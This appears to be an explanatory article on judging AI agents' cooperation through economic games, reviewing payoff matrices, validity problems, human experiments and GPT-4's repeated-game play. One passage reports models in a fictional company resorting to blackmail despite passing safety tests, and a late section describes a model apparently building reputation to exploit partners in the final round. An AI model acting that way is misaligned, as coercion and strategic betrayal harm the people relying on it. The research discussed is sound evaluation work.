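# Judging the Cooperation and Fairness of AI Agents by Economic Games

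## What economic games are and what a score in them is taken to show

Economic games are short, rule-bound interactions in which each combination of choices gives each player a stated payoff, usually in points or money. Economists and psychologists have long used them to study cooperation between people. AI researchers now use them to study AI agents, most often those built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. A researcher describes the game to the model, records its choices, and treats them as evidence of how cooperative or fair the model is. If an AI agent cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the best known of these games, what the researcher can conclude depends on how the game works and on the assumptions needed to get from a single move to a description like "cooperative".

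### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose between cooperating and defecting, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. With the most common set of payoffs, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A grid of this kind is called a payoff matrix. The first number in each cell goes to the player called Row and the second to the player called Column. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row earns more by defecting in both cases, so in game theory terms, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column, so two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

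Game theorists write T for the "temptation" of defecting alone (5 here), R for the "reward" of joint cooperation (3), P for the "punishment" of joint defection (1) and S for the "sucker" payoff of cooperating alone (0). Any game whose payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Many researchers add the condition that R is at least ½(T + S), which the standard payoffs meet, since 3 is more than 2.5. Without it, two players who meet repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

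A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only equilibrium of this game is joint defection, where a player who switches alone falls from 1 point to 0. Joint cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone rises from 3 points to 5. Being the only equilibrium doesn't make joint defection the right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the idea that a game's equilibria are its natural solutions.

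### Coordination and public goods

The Battle of the Sexes, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call by its newer name of Bach or Stravinsky, poses a different problem. Two people want to go to the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Say that each gets 2 points for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's favourite, and 0 if they end up at different concerts:

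| | Column picks Bach | Column picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row picks Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Neither player has a dominant action here, since the best choice is whatever the other chooses. Both going to Bach and both going to Stravinsky are equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises and picks their own favourite two times in three. They then meet only four times in nine and average two thirds of a point each, less than either would get if they both went to the other's favourite. Over many rounds, taking turns gives each an average of 1.5.

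This game has no action labelled "cooperate", so a cooperation rate (the share of decisions in which an agent picks the cooperative action) has no obvious meaning. A tester has to look at the pattern of choices over several rounds. An agent that insists on its favourite every time can still score well if its partner keeps yielding.

The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a three-player version. The payoffs work as if each player held one unit and could either keep it or put it in a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among all three players, including any who kept their unit. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5. If one player keeps the unit while the other two contribute, that player ends up with 2 and the contributors get 1 each. If nobody contributes, everyone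 has 1. Each contributed unit returns only half a unit to its giver, so a player does better by keeping it, whatever the others do, yet the group does best when everyone contributes. Games with this conflict between individual gain and joint benefit, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, are called social dilemmas.

### One round or many

A one-shot game ends after a single choice. In repeated play, the same players meet many times with a record of earlier rounds, which changes which choice serves each player best. If both players know which round is last, they have the same reason to defect in it as in a one-shot game, because nothing comes after it. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure cooperation in the last, so they have reason to defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

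For this reason, researchers often leave the ending to chance. After each round, another follows with a fixed continuation probability δ. One possible partner cooperates until the other player defects, and from then on always defects. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always cooperates with this partner expects 3/(1 − δ) points in total. A player who always defects expects 5 + δ/(1 − δ), from 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later one. Cooperating does at least as well if δ is at least one half. At 0.8, the value in the main experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, the expected totals are 15 for cooperating and 9 for defecting.

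An entirely selfish player can have good reason to cooperate in repeated play, so a high cooperation rate there is weak evidence of goodwill. Such a player may still defect, since defecting in every round remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. Cooperation in a one-shot game is harder to attribute to self-interest, provided the player understood that there was only one round.

### How a language model plays

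A language model only produces text, so other software has to connect it to the game. Van Duijn and colleagues call this software the harness. The harness writes a prompt that describes the rules and payoffs and asks the model to choose. It then converts the reply into a move and looks up the payoffs for that move and the other player's. The model retains nothing between calls on its own, so in a repeated game the harness also records the results of each round and includes them in later prompts.

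Choices made at each of these steps can alter the result. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes such choices in unusual detail. The researchers adapted an experiment that others had run with people in Barcelona in 2014, and gave it to three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). Their first attempt kept the original instructions almost unchanged. The models produced chatty replies instead of reasoning about payoffs, and some cooperated as if this could influence later rounds, although there were none. Words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" seemed to call up familiar textbook scenarios. The researchers therefore cut the background material, randomly labelled the two options A and B, and stated that the game had one round with simultaneous choices.

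With the same model and payoffs, Llama's measured cooperation also depended on how its answers were collected and read. When it was asked for a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random across the different games. When it could write a longer answer and Qwen picked out the choice, it cooperated more in games where cooperating pays. A prompt that led it through the reasoning in steps made this pattern sharper. In the last version, Qwen also filtered out answers with mathematical errors or contradictions, and Llama's remaining choices closely resembled those of the human players.

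A cooperation rate therefore reflects both the model and the procedure used to test it. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also kept revising the prompt until the models gave plausible answers that fitted the payoffs. This removes real misunderstandings, but it builds some of the testers' expectations into the test.

### From a move to a disposition

Suppose a model answers "A", the harness records this as cooperation, and a researcher concludes that the model is cooperative. To draw that conclusion, the researcher has to assume that the model understood the rules, cared about the stated payoffs, chose for the reason the researcher has in mind, and would do the same in other situations.

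Understanding is the easiest of these to check, and the near-random single-letter answers show why testers should check it. Filtering out answers with faulty reasoning helps, but the resulting rate covers only the answers that passed, and an agent in ordinary use may also act on answers the filter would have removed.

A model can also calculate the payoffs correctly and still pursue something else. Cera Palatsi and colleagues included Harmony Games, in which cooperating is the dominant action, so even a selfish player should cooperate. Their models often defected anyway, apparently to "beat" the other player, and the researchers had to add that each player's prize depended only on that player's own points. Before that correction, a tester could easily have mistaken the defections for selfishness, although defecting earned the models fewer points than cooperating would have.

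The same problem arises with cooperation. Standard game theory assumes that the payoffs capture everything the player cares about. Tewolde and colleagues note that their games are dilemmas only on this assumption, so they instruct each model to maximise its own points. An agent that values the other player's points as much as its own would choose the action with the higher joint total. With the standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, when the other player cooperates, the joint total is 6 if the agent cooperates and 5 if it defects. When the other player defects, the totals are 5 and 2. Cooperating is better for this agent in both cases, so it faces no dilemma.

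Even an agent that understands the game and cares about the points can cooperate for several reasons, and a single cooperative move doesn't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the game is often read as a conflict between individual and group rationality, and also as a choice between selfishness and altruism. An agent might cooperate to help the other player or to raise the joint total. It might also cooperate because it dislikes unequal outcomes and expects the other player to cooperate, in which case it would defect if it expected defection.

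Tewolde and colleagues asked the models for their written reasoning and had another model, GPT-5.2, sort it into 15 kinds of justification. In games modified to reward cooperation, for example by repeating them, the most common justifications for cooperating were the player's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. A cooperation rate alone would not have shown this. However, the written reasons are also model output and may not match whatever produced the choice.

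These first three assumptions concern construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is named after. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the issue for psychological tests of language models, and distinguish observable behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. One of their examples is a test of whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In the classic story, a boy leaves the kitchen and his mother moves his chocolate from one cupboard to another. Language models came to answer questions about such stories much as people do, but their performance fell sharply after small changes that altered the logic, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors. Their right answers to the original story had not shown that they had a general understanding of false beliefs.

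The remaining assumption, that the agent would behave the same way elsewhere, concerns external validity, which is whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour outside it. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. A game might reliably predict how an agent will negotiate for reasons unrelated to cooperativeness, or it might measure a real willingness to cooperate that disappears once the agent has a different task. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments in which models from several developers, given email access and conflicting goals in a fictional company, sometimes resorted to blackmail, although they scored well on ordinary safety and judgment tests. The result shows that good behaviour in a test can't be assumed to carry over to other settings. Those tests weren't economic games, so it doesn't show that games fail in the same way.

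### The case for games

Researchers who know all this still have good reasons to use games, since many of the alternatives are worse. A model can say that it values cooperation without giving anything up. A game sets the model's interests, at least as the instructions define them, against someone else's and records what the model chooses. Few widely used tests of AI do anything similar. Tewolde and colleagues looked through the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two that dealt with systems of several agents.

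A tester can also work out a game's dominant actions and equilibria in advance and measure precisely how far an agent departs from them, which is rarely possible with a free-form conversation. Cera Palatsi and colleagues say they chose games partly for this reason, and also because there is a lot of data on how people play and simple rules are easy to put into words.

The greatest advantage may be controlled variation. The 2014 experiment fixed the reward R at 10 and the punishment P at 5 and varied the other two payoffs, which gave 121 different games. Its designers sorted most of the players by four decision rules. An "optimist" looks at the best possible outcome and cooperates if R is greater than T. A "pessimist" looks at the worst and cooperates if S is greater than P. An "envious" player, who wants to stay ahead of the other, cooperates only if S is at least as large as T, and a "trustful"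 player always cooperates. Applied to three games from that range, the rules give these moves:

| Decision rule | Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 12, S = 2) | Stag Hunt (T = 8, S = 2) | Harmony Game (T = 8, S = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Pessimist | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Envious | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Trustful | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

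The Prisoner's Dilemma can't distinguish the optimist, the pessimist and the envious player. The Stag Hunt, in which joint cooperation is best for both players but cooperating alone is worst, separates the optimist from the other two, and the Harmony Game separates the pessimist from the envious player. A set of related games can thus rule out explanations that a single game leaves open, which partly answers the worry about the reasons behind a player's choices. It can't rule out every explanation, and a model may not follow any stable rule.

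Economic games are also easy to repeat. Cera Palatsi and colleagues extended the range to 441 games and had the model play each one 20 times. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions from six models. Collecting this many answers helps with the random variation between a language model's runs, but it doesn't correct for a misleading instruction, which affects every run alike.

### From Axelrod's tournaments to language models

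Researchers were scoring artificial players in these games long before language models existed. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) reported a computer tournament meant as a guide to playing the repeated game well. He invited 14 scientists who had studied the game to submit programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

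Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won Axelrod's first tournament with an average score of 504. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published his analysis and held a second tournament, with 63 programs and matches of random length, and tit-for-tat won again. He attributed its success to four traits: it was nice (it never defects first), retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Many readers took the result as advice for dealings between people and between states.

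In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalyzed the scores from Axelrod's first tournament to see how much the result depended on its design. Axelrod had ranked the programs by total points. Tit-for-tat can never score more than the partner it is playing, so it comes last when programs are ranked by matches won. The researchers also divided the 15 programs into three groups in every possible way, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11 percent of these 756,756 tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 percent. When only the eight "nice" programs played one another, tit-for-tat tied for last.

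The re-analysis shows that a payoff score (an agent's total or average payoff) depends on the scoring rule and the other players as well as on the agent. It doesn't prove that tit-for-tat is a poor strategy, because the programmers wrote their programs for Axelrod's rules and might have written others for a different format. A language model's score also depends on the scoring rule and the other players. Tewolde and colleagues point out that games of this kind measure performance only relative to a particular population of players.

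Research on cooperation in games runs from Axelrod's work through learning algorithms in the 1990s and neural-network agents trained by trial and error in the 2010s to a 2024 contest for language models in social dilemmas described in words. Language models made a large practical difference because they can read the rules of any game and play it. Researchers had to build earlier agents for a specific set-up, which made it hard to say what "the same" agent would be in another game. But anyone could find out why tit-for-tat cooperated by reading its program, which amounts to a single sentence, whereas testers of a language model have to work backwards from its moves and whatever it writes alongside them.

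## What the same games have shown about people

Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about what people's choices in these games mean, and much of that argument also applies to AI agents. If a game is an unreliable measure of cooperativeness in people, testers can't assume that it is more reliable for language models.

### The name of the game

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli fighter pilots play a Prisoner's Dilemma over several rounds. Half of each group was told it was the Community Game and the other half the Wall Street Game, with the names given in Hebrew to the pilots. The two versions differed only in name. Among both students and pilots, cooperation in the first round was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher in the Community Game. Cooperation fell in later rounds, as players answered defection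 with defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

The researchers also asked people who knew the players, the Stanford students' residential assistants and the pilots' instructors, to predict who would cooperate. Their predictions did not distinguish the players who cooperated from those who defected. They also underestimated the effect of the game's name. Even when the researchers drew attention to the name, the predictions shifted by only about 15 to 20 points.

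Cooperativeness could still be a stable trait even if the game's name changes how people play, because the name also gives each player a hint about what the other will do. Someone who likes to cooperate with cooperative partners, and doesn't want to lose out to the rest, could sensibly cooperate in the Community Game and defect in the Wall Street Game. A cooperation rate from either version alone would misdescribe that person. The name can affect payoff scores too. Mitchell Hamline (2024), in a university teaching note on the experiment, reports that most people who played under the Wall Street name ended with fewer points, both individually and as a group.

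### Giving money to a computer

A cooperative choice can also come from a mistake about the rules. In public goods games, many people contribute more when the others contribute more. Researchers call them conditional cooperators and often take the matching as a sign of fairness. However, someone who hasn't noticed that keeping everything always earns more might match the others because they think they will earn more that way.

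Experimenters can separate kindness from confusion by replacing the other players with computers. Nobody benefits from money given to a computer, so concern for others can't explain the gift. *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared contributions in a standard game with those of people who knew that the rest of their group were computers. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) used the same method to examine conditional cooperators. According to ZME Science, each person was told beforehand that they would play with three computers that made random choices. The game multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and split the result four ways, so a player got back 0.4 of each unit contributed and lost 0.6. People still divided into the same types as in games with other people,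 including conditional cooperators, who matched the computers' contributions.

In a 2013 experiment, two of these researchers had already found that people cooperated about as much when they were not told that their contributions helped others as when they were. Making the benefit to others clearer lowered contributions.

Confusion could also explain why contributions usually decline over repeated rounds. The standard explanation is that fair-minded players start out generous and stop when others don't reciprocate. But players who began confused might also learn from their own earnings that contributing loses money. In most experiments, players see both what the others gave and what they themselves earned, so the decline fits either explanation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*,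 separated the two kinds of information in a repeated game with 616 participants in Switzerland and found more support for learning. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached the same conclusion from how fast contributions declined in 237 published games.

Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, disputed a paper that attributed helpful choices to mistakes that disappear with learning. He argued that evidence from different experimental treatments, different cultures and brain studies supports the view that people help others on purpose.

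The dispute resumed in 2024, when Wang, Li and colleagues published *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Their players had to answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before they could start. Afterwards, only 2.5 percent of players in one study and 4 percent in another misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of players in the latter study had failed the comprehension question from the 2016 experiment.

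The large gap comes from the difference between the two questions. Wang, Li and colleagues told players how much the others had contributed and asked what they should contribute to earn the most. The correct answer is nothing. The 2016 question was whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but a player can work out the answer for one case without seeing that it holds in every case. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players believe their own choice can influence the others within the same round, which is another misunderstanding that only the 2016 question would catch.

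Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, noted that Wang, Li and colleagues' players cooperated substantially even with computers. They also cited an experiment in which people gave less to computer groups when the instructions called contributions "donations" instead of "investments". No one could benefit from a donation to a computer, so concern for the group cannot fully explain the effect of the wording.

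These results show that a correct quiz answer is weak evidence of understanding, though they don't prove that all cooperation in public goods games is a mistake. In an earlier experiment with 2,042 people, which Strømland and colleagues cite, about 40 percent got a comprehension question wrong after passing a quiz. Someone testing a language model could use the computer control by telling the model that the other players are simple programs and that nobody receives their points. If the model contributes as much as before, its contributions aren't good evidence of concern for others.

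### From the laboratory to the street

Even people who understand a game and choose generously in it may act differently elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007) gave six reasons to doubt that choices in such games carry over to ordinary life. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises them: experimenters watch the players, choices are unlikely to stay anonymous, context matters in ways that experimenters can't fully control, the stakes are unusual, the participants differ from the people who face the real decisions, and the laboratory artificially limits the options and the time horizon.

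Economists have disputed these doubts ever since, and Camerer reviewed the evidence thoroughly in 2011. More studies had found at least one significant link between a game and behavior outside the laboratory than had found none, which defenders of the games can cite as support. But most of these studies compared one game with one kind of behavior, and researchers are more likely to submit and publish positive results.

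Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez therefore compared several games with several kinds of conduct in the same people. They recruited 363 participants at the London School of Economics in 2012, each of whom came in on three days of the same week. On one of those days, participants played seven one-shot games of four types for real money:

| Game | What happens | What researchers usually read into it |
|---|---|---|
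| Dictator game | One player divides £10, and the other receives whatever share is left | Giving shows altruism |
| Ultimatum game | One player proposes a division of £10, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing | Rejecting shows a readiness to punish unfairness |
| Trust game | One player sends any part of £10, which triples on the way, and the other decides how much to return | Sending shows trust, and returning shows reciprocity |
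| Public goods game | Four players put any part of £10 each into a fund, which doubles and is then split equally | Contributing shows cooperation |

In the laboratory, the games gave sensible results. In the dictator game, 37 percent of players gave nothing, compared with only 3 percent in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse the offer. Players' choices also tended to correlate across games, which suggests that the games measured something consistent about each player.

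On the last day, participants did an unrelated task and collected £30 in cash. As they left, a research assistant made each of them one apparently ordinary request: to help carry boxes, to lend a phone, or to give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory. Of those asked, 88 percent carried the boxes, 70 percent lent their phone, and 33 to 58 percent gave money, depending on the cause.

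The researchers calculated 48 correlations between choices in the games and responses to these requests. Only one was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance alone. The games were slightly better at predicting participants' answers to a questionnaire about past helpfulness, filled in on the first day, but none of those correlations was above 0.2.

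The failure is weaker evidence against the games than it seems, because only 44 to 73 people faced each request. With 50 people, a correlation has to be almost 0.3 to count as significant. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also combined the results of earlier studies in a 2019 article. The average correlation between games and outside conduct was 0.14, and 39.7 percent of the correlations were significant. An experiment with 50 people per request would usually miss a correlation that small. Still, a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in people's conduct.

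Part of the problem is that a single act is a poor sample of how someone generally behaves. Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023) tracked people's everyday helpful acts for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but they predicted behavior much better as the researchers added up more acts and more rounds. This may also partly explain why the residential assistants and instructors did so badly in the Community Game experiment, where they had to predict an opening move.

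Games also predict behavior better when they are more like the situation they are meant to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez started with an ordinary dictator game and changed it in steps. The recipient became a charity's beneficiary instead of another student, players earned the money they could give away, and they made the decision face to face. On a later day, participants walked through a university square where an assistant was collecting for charity. The correlation between giving in the game and donating in the square rose sharply as the game became more like the collection. The changes didn't improve predictions of whether the same people would look at information about volunteering that the researchers emailed them a few weeks later. A game can therefore predict one kind of generosity well without measuring generosity in general.

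Researchers haven't settled which conduct the games ought to predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 linked their games to some real-world setting. Those 34 papers named 46 settings, including bargaining between couples, tipping and military action. With so little agreement, a researcher can dismiss a missing correlation by saying that the game was never meant to predict that conduct, and can justify almost any correlation that does appear by analogy. Testers of AI agents can avoid this by stating beforehand which conduct a score should predict.

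### When the partner is a machine

People's cooperation also depends on whom they believe they are playing. *Exploiting the machine* (2026) reports a 2022 experiment in which 346 students cooperated less with artificial agents than with people in repeated play, although they expected the agents to cooperate. Fear of losing out, a common reason to defect, therefore explains their defection poorly.

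This reluctance isn't universal. In one comparison, participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. The Americans felt bad about exploiting a human partner but not a machine, whereas the Japanese participants reacted similarly to both. The cooperation rate in games between AI agents is therefore a poor guide to how the same agents would fare with people, some of whom may exploit an agent precisely because it cooperates.

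### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers use language models as substitutes for human subjects because a model can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply. Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared the cooperation rates in their models' filtered answers with those of the people in Barcelona, across the 121 games that people had played. They also calculated what players following the Nash equilibrium would do. A correlation of 1 would mean that cooperation rose and fell in step with the human rates from game to game.

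| | Average cooperation rate | Correlation with the human rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 0.480 | |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.402 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.568 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.722 | 0.70 |

Among the three models, the ones that resembled people more cooperated less. Three small models are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that resembling people is different from being cooperative. The correlation measures whether a model cooperates in the same games as people, not how much it cooperates overall. Llama had the highest correlation even though it cooperated less often than the human players.

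People are also an odd standard for cooperativeness. In the Barcelona experiment, 30 percent of players followed the "envious" rule and only 17 percent the "trustful" one, so an AI that imitated them perfectly would copy their envy too. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also describe an early experiment in which a GPT-3 model, given no instructions about what to value, consistently chose the outcome with the highest joint payoff. To reproduce human choices, the experimenters had to make the model less cooperative, using a mixture in which 52 percent of the simulated players were selfish, 32 percent cared about the joint payoff and 15 percent disliked inequality.

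The resemblance can also result merely from the choice of test. In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) repeated with four AI models an experiment in which 162 Japanese students played Prisoner's Dilemmas for different stakes. Each player could keep 100, 200 or 400 yen or give it to the other player, who then received double. The students cooperated less as the stakes rose. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all failed to reproduce the human pattern overall, and GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time. Newer models have since replaced all four.

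Each prompt contained three games, one for each stake. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, regardless of the stakes. When the stakes increased from game to game, cooperation therefore fell, as it had among the students. When the researchers reversed the order, cooperation rose with the stakes. A tester who had used only the increasing order could have concluded that these models respond to money as people do.

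## GPT-4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes: high payoffs without cooperation

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) in Tübingen compared how GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and the older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played repeated games. GPT-4 earned the most points overall and did well in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it failed to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. Much newer models have since replaced all three. The results still matter for judging the use of games to test AI agents, because the researchers published the moves as well as the scores, and the scores alone would mislead a tester about how GPT-4 treated its partners.

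### Scores from 144 games

The researchers used 144 games in which two players each choose between two options, and sorted the games into six families. Each model played every other model and a copy of itself, in both positions, for ten rounds per match and 1,224 matches in total. The prompt gave the payoffs in plain sentences, the number of rounds and the results so far. The researchers labelled the options F and J so that words like "cooperate" wouldn't influence the choice. The model had to answer with a single token (the unit of text a language model produces), and the researchers set the randomness of its answers to zero.

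To compare games with different payoffs, they divided each player's total by the most that player could have earned if both players had always done what was best for that player. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, *Playing repeated games with large language models*, gives these scores for GPT-4 and for four other models (Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003):

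| Family | What the games have in common | GPT-4 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | The same outcome is best for both players | 0.992 | 0.878–0.988 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Individual incentives lead to an outcome that is worse for both | 0.871 | 0.731–0.841 |
| Unfair | One player can always come out ahead by playing correctly | 0.836 | 0.641–0.833 |
| Cyclic | No combination of choices is stable | 0.806 | 0.634–0.793 |
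| Biased | Both gain by matching but prefer different options | 0.798 | 0.629–0.794 |
| Second-best | Both do better by settling for their second-best outcome | 0.763 | 0.473–0.735 |

GPT-4 came first in every family. However, a score of this kind can't be read as a measure of cooperation, because of the maximum it uses. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns the most by defecting every time while the other player cooperates every time. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, used here only as an illustration, that is 50 points over ten rounds:

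| Behavior over ten rounds | Points | Share of the maximum | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always defects, the other always cooperates | 50 and 0 | 100% and 0% | 50 |
| Both always cooperate | 30 and 30 | 60% each | 60 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 25 and 25 | 50% each | 50 |
| Both always defect | 10 and 10 | 20% each | 20 |

A player who exploits a constant cooperator gets a perfect score, while two players who cooperate throughout get 60 percent each. For their detailed tests, Akata and colleagues used payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, which give two cooperators 80 percent each. Exploitation still scores higher than mutual cooperation, as it does in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because the temptation payoff is by definition larger than the reward.

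### How GPT-4 earned its points in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the detailed tests, the models played one another and three simple programs. One program always cooperated and another always defected. The third defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, to see whether a model would start trusting it again. Akata and colleagues report these results for GPT-4:

| Partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
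|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 of 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Another copy of GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Defects once, then cooperates | 9 of 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Always defects | 9 of 10 | 45 | 55 |

GPT-4 started by cooperating and continued to do so for as long as its partner did. The third program defected only in the first round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 got nothing in that round and 10 points in each of the other nine, so it earned more from this program than from one that always cooperated.

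Akata and colleagues say GPT-4 does well in these games because it mostly defects. That fits its matches against partners that defected, but GPT-4 cooperated in every round with those that didn't. Against the constant cooperator, it earned 80 points, though it could have earned 100 by defecting. Claude 2 defected against the same program in nine rounds out of ten and earned 98. GPT-4's cooperation rate was 100 percent with one simple partner and 10 percent with another, so a tester who used only one of them would have reached a very different conclusion about how cooperative it is.

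The payoffs also depended on how many partners could be exploited. Four of the eight players, including Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, never responded to a defection. Averaged over all eight partners, the one-line program that always defects earned 80 points, Claude 2 about 79, GPT-4 about 73 and the constant cooperator 51. The paper describes GPT-4 as generally better than the other players, which is true of their combined average of about 61, but not of the program that always defects.

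To test whether GPT-4 kept defecting because it hadn't detected that its partner was cooperating again, the researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points against this program instead of 90. The researchers also changed the order and names of the options, the currency and the surrounding story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions.

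GPT-4 did become more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes. They tried this because people are more forgiving in repeated games when they know that a partner's moves sometimes go wrong. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 then started cooperating again in round 3. If it cooperated from there to the end, both players would finish with 74 points. GPT-4 would score 16 points less than if it never forgave, its partner would score 64 more, and their joint total would rise from 100 to 148. By most people's standards this is better behavior, but it would lower GPT-4's payoff score.

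It's harder to say what the added sentence changed, because two explanations fit the same moves. GPT-4 may have treated the first defection as an accident, as a person might, or it may have treated the sentence as a hint that the researchers wanted it to forgive.

### Why defection is defensible when the last round is known

GPT-4's prompt specified ten rounds, so there is an argument for defecting in the last round and therefore in every earlier one. Akata and colleagues accept that GPT-4's continued defection is the equilibrium strategy in this game. Against the program that defects once, defecting is better even without that argument, because the program cooperates in every round after the first whatever GPT-4 does. Defecting earns GPT-4 2 extra points in each of those rounds.

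Defection is less attractive against a partner that responds to it. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies the other player's previous move. Under the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues, a player who defects against it in all ten rounds earns 55 points, 10 in the first round and 5 in each of the others. A player who always cooperates earns 80, and one who defects only in the last round earns 82. The round-by-round argument for defection assumes that each player expects the other to follow the same reasoning. A player who expects to face tit-for-tat has no reason to defect before the last round, even when they know which round is last.

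GPT-4's own moves don't fit the equilibrium either. A player following the equilibrium strategy would defect from the first round, but GPT-4 opened with cooperation. When it played a copy of itself, both copies still cooperated in round 10, where either could have gained 2 points by defecting. In further experiments, GPT-4 didn't change its behavior in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue, whereas people often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Game theory can therefore justify GPT-4's defections after the first one, but it probably doesn't explain them.

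Some newer models do cooperate less in the last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models with prompts structured like those in the Tübingen study. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated at the start and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round.

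A cooperation rate does not capture this kind of difference. In a ten-round game, an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and exploits its partner in the last has a rate of 90 percent, and so does an agent that defects once by accident in round 4. The difference matters a great deal to anyone relying on the agent, because the first agent defects exactly when its partner can no longer respond.

Affonso interprets the Gemini pattern as building a reputation to exploit it, and the Claude pattern as valuing cooperation for its own sake. Affonso acknowledges that the second interpretation is less secure, because a model that doesn't reason backward from the last round would also keep cooperating. Each of the most advanced models also played each combination of game and partner only once, and only against fixed programs.

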